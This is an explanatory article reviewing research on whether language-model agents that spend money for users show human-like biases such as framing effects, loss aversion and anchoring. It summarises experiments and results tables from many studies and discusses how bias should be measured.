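# Human-like economic irrationality in AI agents that spend money for users

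## What counts as a biased choice when an agent spends someone else's money

Human-like economic irrationality in AI agents is the tendency of language models, when choosing on someone's behalf, to repeat errors that psychologists first found in people. An agent here is a language model that can take actions such as searching, bargaining, paying or trading. Its principal is the person or firm whose money it spends and whose interests it should serve. A bias is a systematic shift in choice caused by something that should not matter to the chooser's goals, such as the wording of an offer or an arbitrary number at the top of the page.

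Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy a frying pan for less than $60. The agent searches a few shops, compares pans and chooses one for $55. With ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI launched in November 2026, she reviews the item, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a stand-in card number, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). When she reviews the purchase, she can catch a wrong size or a strange total, but it would be much harder to notice that the agent passed over a good $38 pan because the shop had put a worse, more expensive pan next to the $55 one.

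Purchases like this are moving from demonstration to ordinary use. On December 2, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI had opened Dots, its personal agents inside ChatGPT, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Access had previously cost $100. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot that notices a $300 price drop on a TV its user has already bought and starts a refund request once the user approves. Wallet launched first on the more expensive Pro plan in the United States, which covers a small part of the 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users mentioned in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Amazon and United Airlines don't allow such agents. But Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*,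 quoted the company as saying it expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. A spending limit caps what a bad choice can cost, but it doesn't affect which pan the agent picks below the limit, and once purchases are fully delegated, nobody checks that choice before the agent pays.

Economists have long studied what goes wrong when one party decides for another with imperfect information and perhaps different aims. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) proposed a research field for cases where a language model makes the decision. They point out that such an agent never observes what its user wants and has only proxies, such as the prompt, the conversation so far, past behaviour and perhaps some demographic facts. The developer's design choices also shape its behaviour. The paper contains no experiments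 and is mostly a list of open questions, including how stable the agents' choices are across prompts and what happens to a market when large numbers of agents update at once.

Developers train these models in stages, and a bias could enter at any of them. A base model, such as GPT-3's DaVinci or Mistral-7B, has been trained only to predict text, using a vast amount of human writing. It may well respond to a question with more questions, so *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared how likely each candidate answer was instead of having the model write a reply. Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples of instructions and good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it towards answers that human raters prefer. A reasoning model has been trained further still, usually on tasks with checkable answers, to work through a problem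 step by step before it answers.

### The standard of rational choice

To call a choice irrational one needs a standard, and the usual one has two parts. The first is expected utility. Write u(x) for how much the chooser values ending up with x. An option that leads to x₁ with probability p₁, to x₂ with probability p₂ and so on has the expected utility

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

and a rational chooser takes the option with the highest EU. The formula leaves u open. A person to whom each extra dollar matters a little less than the last will take a sure $500 over a coin flip for $1,000. A person who values every dollar alike will be indifferent between them. Neither is making a mistake.

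The second part is invariance, which means that the same options must lead to the same choice however someone describes or orders them. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people violating it in a classic 1979 demonstration. They told people to imagine they had received $1,000, then offered them either a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 or a sure gain of $500. Most took the sure gain. In a second question, people imagined they had received $2,000 and chose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. Most now preferred to gamble, even though both questions offer the same final outcomes. One option leaves the person $1,500 richer for certain, and the other leaves them $1,000 or $2,000 richer with equal odds. A chooser who applied the formula to final wealth would pick the same option both times (unless the two tied), but one cannot assume that an agent applies the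 formula.

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) divides the standard much more finely, into 64 elements of rational decision-making, and tests 14 models on 49 of them with 24,500 multiple-choice questions. It scores answers about gambles against risk neutrality, which means valuing every dollar equally, but describes this as a reference point that will not suit every circumstance. A successor benchmark, *STEER-ME* (2025), covers 58 elements of reasoning about supply and demand and reports results for 27 models.

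### Behaviour that only resembles bias

An agent can choose badly without being biased. Language models answer partly at random, so the same question can get different replies, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Reusens and colleagues use economists' notation for this, U = V + ε, where V is the systematic part of utility and ε is the noise. Noise makes the agent overpay on one purchase and get a good deal on the next, and its effect on which option is chosen most often shrinks as the experimenter repeats the question. A bias is part of V and shifts choices in the same direction every time. Because many people may use the same model, a bias can shift all their choices in that direction.

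Lack of skill is harder to rule out. An agent that cannot work out whether 15% off an $80 pan beats a $10 coupon will pick the wrong deal however the offers are worded. Raman and colleagues address this by scoring a model's arithmetic and probability skills separately from its ability to avoid biases.

An agent that always pays extra for French pans may be following its principal's taste. Even a strange preference breaks no rule of rationality if it stays the same however the options are described, but we can't judge whether it serves the principal without knowing what the principal wants. The shopping experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) therefore give the agent a profile of its user, who may be "on a tight budget" or may not trust recommendations from experts. If the agent still buys a product because of an expert's badge when the user doesn't trust experts,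 the user's taste can't explain the choice.

A choice is hardest to classify as biased when it could be a sensible inference from a cue. A high price may signal quality, and a seller's opening offer may carry information about what the product costs elsewhere. An agent or a person with little else to go on is right to use such cues. To show a bias, the experimenter therefore has to make the cue irrelevant to the goal, for instance by telling the agent that a number was drawn at random, or by stating each product's quality directly so that the price adds no information about it. Real shops do neither, so a result from a realistic shop page usually can't fully rule out a sensible inference.

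### Why consistency is not enough

Checking only whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another might avoid these difficulties. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In each task, the model divided 100 points between two goods at given prices. Each run had 25 tasks with randomly drawn prices, and the model completed 100 runs in each of four domains: two risky assets, money today against money in a month, money for oneself against money for a stranger, and meat against tomatoes. A representative sample of 347 Americans did the same tasks.

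Chen and colleagues tested choices against the generalized axiom of revealed preference. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded B, she has revealed that she likes A at least as much as B. She contradicts herself if a chain of such choices ranks A at least as high as B, but she buys B when A would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved that some well-behaved utility function could have produced a set of choices exactly when the set contains no such contradictions. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no contradictions and 0.95 means roughly that the shopper could have satisfied her own preferences equally well with 5% less money.

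Average consistency scores in the experiment by Chen and colleagues:

| Choice between | People, standard wording | GPT-3.5, standard wording | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself or a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
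| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people in every domain. Luck does not explain this, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random broke the axiom. Chen and colleagues then changed how the prompt stated prices, from "1 point = 2 units" to "0.5 points = 1 unit", which left the affordable bundles identical. The scores fell in all four domains, and in three of them the model almost stopped responding to price in the normal way. The correlation between a good's relative price and the relative amount bought should be strongly negative, but for the risky assets it went from −0.984 to −0.053. For the split with a stranger it went from −0.951 to +0.267, so the model tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. Scores also fell when the model had to pick from a list of eleven ready-made splits instead of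 choosing freely. Both changes lowered people's scores too, but by less.

The cause is uncertain. Chen and colleagues suggest that phrases like "50-50 split" are common in writing about dividing money, and that the model fell back on the midpoint when the price format was unfamiliar. If that is right, part of the drop is closer to a lack of skill than to bias in the human sense. The distinction makes little difference to the principal, because the seller still chooses the price format.

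An agent can also score high on consistency while acting on the wrong preferences. If it always spent exactly half its points on meat and half on tomatoes, it would earn a perfect 1, even if its user disliked tomatoes. GPT-3.5 did better than that, because in the standard wording it bought more of the cheaper good. But in the three domains other than risky assets, it weighted the two goods in each pair almost equally, including meat against tomatoes and itself against a stranger. The weight on the first good was between 0.501 and 0.512, where 0.5 means equal weight on both.

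GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that the test used only two goods and fairly few budgets. The paper also cites later work in which assigning a model a role such as "biotechnology expert" made its choices substantially less consistent. Newer evidence supports the main finding, though. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which examines portfolio choices by several models, separates coherence about economic content from invariance to economically irrelevant features. The models were coherent, in that their choices across menus of options were rarely circular, but they lacked invariance.

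### Matched pairs and the bias score

A test for bias therefore has to compare descriptions. The experimenter writes two versions of one problem, a control without the biasing feature and a treatment with it, keeps everything else as close as possible, and counts how often the model picks a particular "target" option in each. Itzhak and colleagues define the bias score as

bias score = (share choosing the target in treatment) − (share choosing the target in control).

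If an agent picks the $55 pan in 90% of treatment trials and 70% of control trials, its score is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Scores can range from −1 to 1. A positive score means the treatment shifted the agent's choices in the same direction it shifts people's, and zero means no shift on average. The 70% does not count against the agent, which may have good reasons to choose that pan.

One test by Itzhak and colleagues shows how well comparing choices across two versions of a problem suits the definition of rationality. In the treatment version, the model chooses between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. The control version divides both probabilities by four, so the choice is between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. This cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. Choosing the same prize both times is therefore rational, whichever prize it is, but people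 tend to choose the sure $3,000 in the first version and the chance of $4,000 in the second. Itzhak and colleagues define rationality more strictly, as always choosing the higher expected value in dollars, but their score does not depend on this because anyone who chooses the same prize both times scores zero.

The decoy effect needs more careful measurement. It is a shift towards one option, the target, after the experimenter adds a third that is plainly worse than the target, like the overpriced pan in the shop. A model that picks at random will choose the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so it scores about −0.17 without any bias. The base model DaVinci scored −0.15 and −0.17 on the two decoy tests in *Instructed to Bias*, which looks a lot like guessing. Averages can also mislead, because an agent that shifts towards the target for phones and away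 from it for cars may average zero.

### Sixteen classic questions for twelve models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2025, revised January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues report what they call the most comprehensive set of such experiments to date. They tested three models from each of four families to compare large models with small ones and newer models with older ones.

| Family | Large model | Smaller version | Predecessor |
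|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Claude | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 2 |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Llama | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 70B |

Six of the sixteen questions are about preferences. They include the gain-and-loss pair from Kahneman and Tversky, and others on loss aversion, the weighting of probabilities, narrow framing (judging one choice in isolation), the avoidance of unknown odds, and impatience. The other ten are about beliefs. Three of these test whether the model neglects sample size, two test overconfidence, and the rest cover errors such as the gambler's fallacy and anchoring (the pull of an estimate towards an irrelevant number seen beforehand). The standard of rationality for beliefs is Bayes' law, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

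Bini and colleagues put each question to each model 100 times, at a temperature of 0.5, and treated every call as one participant. For most questions, the model had to return a choice, give a confidence between 0 and 1, explain itself in under 50 words, and label its reasoning as more intuitive or more analytical. They classed a reply as rational if it fit expected utility and Bayes' law, as human-like if it was irrational but matched what most people answered in the original experiment, and as "other" in all remaining cases. Broadly, larger and newer models were more human-like on preferences and more rational on beliefs.

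The design has two weaknesses that particularly affect the gain-and-loss question. First, both scenarios appear in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them as completely separate, so a model could recognise that they are the same gamble and answer accordingly. Second, the test differs from shopping, where an agent sees only one description, written by the seller. I think seeing both scenarios should mostly help a model to be consistent, so human-like answers under these conditions are fairly strong evidence of a framing effect, and rational answers are weaker evidence of its absence.

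The sorting rule is also a problem, because Bini and colleagues count a reply to this question as rational only if the model chooses the safe option in both scenarios. A model that gambles both times is classified as "other", although its choices are consistent and some utility function would recommend them. For a risk-neutral chooser, the standard that Raman and colleagues use, both options are worth $1,500 in both scenarios, so any pair of answers is acceptable, including the human-like one. A model that always breaks the tie by the wording is still reacting to the wording, but its principal loses nothing on average. The rule had little effect on the counts for the four large models, because none of their replies to this question were classified as "other".

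The age of the twelve models is a separate limit. All of them came out between 2022 and 2024, whereas Dots now run on models of the GPT-6 generation, according to Forlini.

### When the principal is biased

Users have biases of their own. Suppose the woman with the frying pan would buy a $12 warranty if the shop called it protection against losing her money, but not if the shop called it an optional extra. Her agent could make the choice she would make, or the one she would endorse on reflection.

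There are good reasons for an agent to choose as the user would. It is her money, and an agent that overrules her for being irrational replaces her idea of good sense with its developer's. The agent is also poorly placed to judge whether she is biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that, for a certain kind of fixed bias, an observer who sees only actions can never tell a biased person from an unbiased one in different circumstances. A woman who always buys the warranty on her pans may be too sensitive to losses, or she may have a stove that ruins pans. And for many people, past choices are the best instructions they can give. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their attitude to risk to an AI agent through either earlier lottery choices or a written prompt. About half did better with the choices and a quarter with the prompt, while for the rest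 it made no difference.

"The choice she would make" depends on the wording, which the shop picks, so an agent that copies her faithfully lets the seller decide. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people may regret satisfying a preference now, or may come to approve of what now feels like a sacrifice, so one should judge a course of action by the preferences the person holds at the end. The paper acknowledges that the judgment then depends on when the end is. Reflection may not uncover a settled preference either. According to *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), preferences in new situations form through reflection and seldom exist beforehand. An agent that prompts its principal to reflect therefore helps form the preference it then serves.

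When a user's choice changes only because the wording does, the case for following what she would choose on reflection seems stronger, since copying her gives no single answer. When she has a stable taste, the agent should probably follow it, even if it is a dislike of risk that costs her money on average. If the agent can't tell which applies, it can show her both descriptions of the warranty and ask. That is easy while Wallet stops for approval at every purchase, but under the pre-approved spending that OpenAI expects, the agent would need her answer in advance.

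## Framing the same outcome as a gain or a loss

A framing effect is a change of choice that occurs when someone describes the same outcomes differently, for example as gains or as losses. The standard example with money is Kahneman and Tversky's pair of questions about $1,000 and $2,000, which lead to the same final sums:

| Starting gift | Sure option | Gamble, if it goes well | Gamble, if it goes badly |
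|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000 + $500 = $1,500 | $1,000 + $1,000 = $2,000 | $1,000 + $0 = $1,000 |
| $2,000 | $2,000 − $500 = $1,500 | $2,000 − $0 = $2,000 | $2,000 − $1,000 = $1,000 |

### Why people switch

Kahneman and Tversky explained the switch with prospect theory. On this account people don't evaluate final wealth. They evaluate changes from a reference point, which is usually whatever they have now. Write x for the change in dollars. With the numbers that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of a change is

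v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters slightly less than the one before.

In the first question the reference point is $1,000. The sure gain of $500 is worth 500^0.88, or about 237. Winning $1,000 is worth about 437, so a 50% chance of it is worth about 218, and the sure gain is preferred. In the second question the reference point is $2,000. The sure loss of $500 is worth −2.25 × 237, or about −534. The gamble is worth −2.25 × 218, or about −491, so it is now preferred.

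Under the same formula, a person would trade the gamble in the first question for a sure gain of about $455, ending with $1,455. In the second question, they would accept a sure loss of at most $455 to avoid the gamble, ending with $1,545. They therefore value the same gamble $90 more when it is described as a loss. A seller who controlled the wording could in principle take that $90 from them by buying the gamble at the lower price and selling it back at the higher one.

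This calculation leaves out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that says people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Including it would strengthen both preferences, because people usually give a 50% chance a weight somewhat below one half, which makes the gamble less attractive as a gain and less painful as a loss.

### Loss aversion and leaked information

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. People often confuse it with framing. The 2.25 in the formula represents loss aversion, but in the question about losses it multiplies both options, so it can't affect which one is chosen. The choice would still reverse if the 2.25 were replaced with 1, because the reversal comes entirely from the exponent.

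Loss aversion matters when a single gamble could bring either a gain or a loss. A 50:50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 is worth $5 on average, but its value under the formula is about −33, and the prize would have to rise to about $251 before the person accepted. Ordinary caution can't easily justify refusing. If someone's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a common assumption in economics, the bet is worth taking if they own more than $1,100.

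A description can also change a choice by conveying new information, which is not a framing effect. If a shop adds that a pan "cannot be returned", an agent that then offers less is behaving sensibly, because it has learned a fact about the pan. "90% of buyers kept this pan" and "10% of buyers returned this pan" are much closer to a pure frame, though a careful reader might still wonder why the seller mentioned returns.

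### Results from the GPT-4 generation

Bini and colleagues gave the $1,000 and $2,000 questions to their twelve models, and tested loss aversion separately with the $110 bet. These are the shares of human-like replies from the four large models:

| Model | Switched between gain and loss wording | Turned down the $110 bet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 100% | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 88% |
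| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 0% |

All the remaining replies counted as rational. Llama 3 70B took the sure option under both wordings every time. GPT-4 always switched with the wording but never refused the bet, as one would expect if framing and loss aversion are separate biases. Every run used the same text, so the 100% figures show that a model's answer to this one question was stable, but they are weak evidence about other offers.

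Newer models look less human on loss aversion. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) fitted prospect theory to the choices of nine models and estimated the loss multiplier at between 0.88 and 1.59, where 1 means no loss aversion. The human benchmarks it cites are 2.25 and, from a recent meta-analysis, 1.96. GPT-5-nano's multiplier was barely above 1. Most of the models were still risk-averse, usually choosing a sure amount over a gamble with the same expected value. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found multipliers near 1 for the reasoning versions of Qwen3, using 50:50 gambles between a gain and a loss. An agent built on such a model probably won't turn down good small bets just because they could end in a loss.

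### Eighty-two models and a voting game

The effect of framing has not faded in the same way. The study with the widest range of models, *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), tested 82 models from 11 families. In its survival game, everyone votes for A or B. Those who choose A survive whatever happens, and those who choose B survive if at least half of the voters also choose B. One version states directly that the model will survive if it picks A. The other describes what happens to the group. If most choose A, the B voters die, and if most choose B, everyone survives. Each model answered each version 20 times, each time in a fresh session with no contact with other models.

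The share choosing B rose from 4.3% under the first wording to 68.8% under the second. It rose from 0% to 100% for the three Mistral models, from 0% to 71% for Claude, and from 9% to 71% for GPT. Gemini's share rose less, from 0% to 38%. DeepSeek's rise from 25% to 35% could be due to chance. These shares count refusals as not choosing B, and over a quarter of Claude's replies were refusals or otherwise unusable. The shift was smaller in runs with visible reasoning.

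The jump of 64.5 points is very large, but it is poor evidence for the gain-loss effect. Wang and Zhang check that each vote leads to the same outcome under both wordings, and it does except in an exact tie, which the second wording doesn't cover. But the right vote also depends on how the others will vote and whether the voter cares about them. The words "everyone will survive" may give a model good reason to predict more votes for B, which would make B both safer and kinder. The first wording also states that A is safe, while the second only implies it. The experiment shows that wording can dominate a model's choice, but it doesn't show that models gamble to avoid losses, and it involves no money.

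### Sure options against gambles in 2026

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) follows Kahneman and Tversky's design much more closely. It uses four scenarios, each with 600 units at stake: people in an outbreak, a $600,000 reserve fund (counted in thousands), municipal equipment in a storm, and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option always keeps a third of the units. The risky option keeps all or none of them, and the chance of keeping all is 1 in 3 in two scenarios and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two. Each scenario has a gain version ("$200,000 is preserved for certain") and a loss version.

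In some runs, the models could also read up to two, three or four of seven information cards before choosing. The cards covered subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. This is more like an agent's work, since agents normally gather information before spending. The gap below is the share choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

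| Model | Safe under gain wording, no cards | Safe under loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

Without cards, all six models shifted substantially in the same direction as humans. With four cards, the gap between the two framings nearly vanished for GPT-4.1 and grew slightly for GPT-4o-mini. These results don't establish that reading the cards made most models less sensitive to wording, because the cards mostly gave reasons against the gamble and may have only pushed the models towards the safe option. The prompt format also changed between the runs with and without cards.

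Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same scenarios to 198 students. When they opened at most one card before deciding, the students chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. This gap, 19 points before rounding, is smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards. But the comparison is shaky because each student saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains and the storm and the wildfire only as losses, always in that order.

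The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and all answered without a reasoning step. The evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of question. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on whether a person should take a risky step such as an investment, a treatment or a legal claim, with no sure option for comparison. The prompt gave either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure, for example 60% or 40%, and the model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The benchmark has 240 scenarios in healthcare, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights, each at four levels of probability.

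The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Outright reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. Usually the model was uncertain when it read about the chance of success and said no when it read about the chance of failure, or it went from yes to uncertain. The rates by model were:

| Model | Recommendation changed with the wording |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
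| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found that models of this type were insensitive to framing, but their test turned wins into losses rather than describing the same outcome in two ways. Random variation doesn't explain the changes in answers. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, Zhang and colleagues found that answers differed much more between the two wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording.

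In 681 of 6,644 comparisons, or about 10%, the answer changed from "yes" under success wording to "uncertain" under failure wording. That shift is often harmless for someone who only wants advice, but an agent with permission to pay that buys only on a clear yes would have made the purchase only under the success wording.

### Are the models reciting a textbook?

Textbooks have printed the classic framing problems for decades, typically with the majority's answer and an explanation of why it is inconsistent. A model trained on this material may simply repeat it, in which case its reply is weak evidence of how it would treat an unfamiliar offer. The model would look biased if it repeated the majority's answer and rational if it repeated the explanation. Such repetition could therefore explain the results of Bini and colleagues, in which three large models always switched and the fourth never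 did.

The worry is reasonable. When Suri, Slater and colleagues began the work reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), ChatGPT consistently failed the Linda problem. In that problem, people read about a politically active woman and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suri described ChatGPT's failure in a widely read social media post, and the next day ChatGPT got the problem right. The team suspected that human feedback had corrected it, so they wrote new problems.

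Researchers asked GPT-3.5 how a doctor would rate a drug on a scale from 1 to 7. It answered 5 in all eleven runs when the prompt said that 70 of 100 patients had improved, and 4 in all eleven when it said that 30 had not. People's average ratings were 5.2 and 4.6, respectively. Psychologists call this attribute framing because it involves rating one thing rather than choosing between a sure option and a gamble. The result still shows that a model can respond to framing in a problem it is unlikely to have memorised.

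Three years later, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper contrast on the same probability rule. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, they tested Jev, a decision model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. They gave it a classic version of the problem and an edited one, 500 times each. Jev was right every time on the classic version and wrong every time on the edited one. Across 30 further versions, 54% of its replies were wrong. They note that this doesn't prove memorisation, but a good score on a famous problem can't be taken as evidence that a model follows the underlying rule.

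The framing results are harder to interpret. In the classic human experiment, the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% under gain wording to 22% under loss wording. Jev's share fell only from 100% to 97%, and in an edited version of the problem it chose the certain option every time. Its probabilities changed far more than its choices did. Loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points in the original problem but lowered it by 11 points in the edited version, the opposite of the human pattern.

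Those hidden shifts can matter to a user even when the preferred option stays the same. Jev's reported confidence implies that, in the original problem, it gave the certain option a probability of about 95% under gain wording and about 60% under loss wording. Software that acts alone above 80% and otherwise asks its user would have acted under the gain wording but asked under the loss wording.

Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios allow a more direct check, because one of them closely resembles the famous "Asian disease" problem, which describes the same programme as either saving 200 of 600 people or letting 400 die. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, almost all the remaining gap came from the outbreak worded as "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it in at least 96.7% of runs in every other scenario,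 including the reserve fund described as a loss. Familiarity with the problem might explain this, as might the mention of death or the fact that "200 people are saved" doesn't say what happens to the other 400.

But recitation of the disease problem can't explain the rest. Without cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points in both the original set of scenarios and the mirrored set, where each topic appeared in the opposite frame. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o-mini kept large gaps in both sets even with cards. All four scenarios reuse the textbook's numbers, with 600 units at stake and 200 of them safe, so a model might recognise the template under a new story. That is a weaker explanation for the result from Zhang and colleagues' 240 scenarios, which have no sure option and don't follow the template, although in that result the answers mostly moved to or from "uncertain".

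Recitation therefore probably distorts the size of the effect on famous problems, but models also respond to frames in new problems. How strongly they respond is hard to predict. Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased their original scenarios, keeping every number and the gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap differed between versions by 7 points for the steadiest model and by 50 for the least steady.

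## Anchoring on numbers that should not matter

Anchoring is the shift of an estimate, price or offer towards an irrelevant number seen beforehand. Unlike a frame, which redescribes the offer itself, an anchor can be unrelated to the offer. In a 1974 demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that looked fair but always stopped at 10 or 65. They asked people whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of United Nations members, and then asked for a best estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

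### The anchoring index

The usual measure of the pull is

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor).

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. Human studies typically find values of 0.4 to 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025).

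Suppose an agent has to estimate a fair price for a used bicycle, and the page shows a randomly drawn ticket number above the description. In half the runs the number is 100, and the median estimate is $260. In the other half it is 500, and the median estimate is $380. The index is (380 − 260) ÷ (500 − 100) = 0.30, so each extra point on the ticket adds 30 cents to the estimate. If the agent treats its estimate as the most it will pay, the ticket can cost the user up to $120. The index doesn't measure accuracy, so an agent that values every bicycle at $900 would get the best possible score, 0.

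### Why an anchored agent can look orderly

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, used the last two digits of students' social security numbers as anchors. The students said whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, then stated the most they would pay. Those with digits in the lowest fifth offered about $16 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the highest fifth about $56. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and a better wine above an ordinary one. An arbitrary number had set the level of their valuations, but the valuations stayed consistent with one another, which is the pattern the paper's title refers to.

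An agent could do the same. Suppose a stray number leads it to value a small pan at $30, and it then values a large one at $40 and a set at $100. In another session, a higher number leads it to value the same items at $60, $80 and $200. Both lists are sensible, since the larger pan is worth more than the small one and the ratios between the items are the same. A consistency test like the one Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 compares a chooser's decisions with each other, so both sessions could get a perfect score. The error shows only when someone compares sessions that began with different numbers.

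### Random numbers and informative ones

A list price or an expert's estimate is often a sensible guide, so an agent that moves towards it is not necessarily biased. Opening offers in a negotiation and crossed-out "was" prices in shops are harder cases, because someone with an interest in the result chose the number, but it may still be informative. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that opening offers closely track final prices.

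Choosing a number at random doesn't remove the ambiguity unless the model is told that the number is random. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies models that grade other models' work. Some of the earlier scores shown to the grader were random, and so unrelated to the answer's quality. But earlier scores are normally informative, so a grader that doesn't know they are random has some reason to use them.

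A better design presents the same number in two ways. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, took 50 factual questions and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true answer and at the true answer divided by 1.5. One prompt attributes the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributes it to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculates an index for each, using logarithms so that doubling an estimate counts as much as halving it:

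index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] ÷ [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

In an invented example, an item is worth $100 and the anchors are $150 and $67. If the model's estimates are $105 and $95 when the anchors are random, the index is about 0.12. If they are $130 and $80 when the anchors come from a reliable source, it is about 0.60. Only the 0.12 is bias, and the difference of 0.48 shows how well the model distinguishes a reliable source from a useless one. Jhang points out that a model with the right answer may reasonably ignore both sources, so a difference of zero isn't necessarily a fault.

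### From the bartender's books to the wheel

In one of the early tests, Suri and colleagues considered classic questions such as the one about wine and social security numbers, but avoided them because ChatGPT in 2023 was reluctant to give definite answers about money. They instead asked GPT-3.5 to think of a random number, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200. It then had to say whether John, a bartender in Memphis, owned more or fewer books than that, and finally how many he owned. Each version ran 30 times, and 60 people answered the same questions.

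| | Average after 10–20 | Average after 100–200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.8 books | 106.0 books |
| People | 22.5 books | 80.5 books |

If the random numbers averaged 15 and 150, these results correspond to an index of roughly 0.63 for GPT-3.5 and 0.43 for people. Ten trials with GPT-4 gave similar averages, 22.0 and 94.3. The anchor was clearly arbitrary, since the model had made it up. But nobody can know how many books John owns, so an anchor could easily influence the answer.

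Bini and colleagues reused the wheel-of-fortune question about African countries. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave rational answers every time. Llama 3 70B gave human-like answers in 100% of its replies, and Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers in 57% and rational ones in 43%. The researchers stated in the prompt that the wheel had produced the number at random, so the models that gave human-like answers had no good reason to use it.

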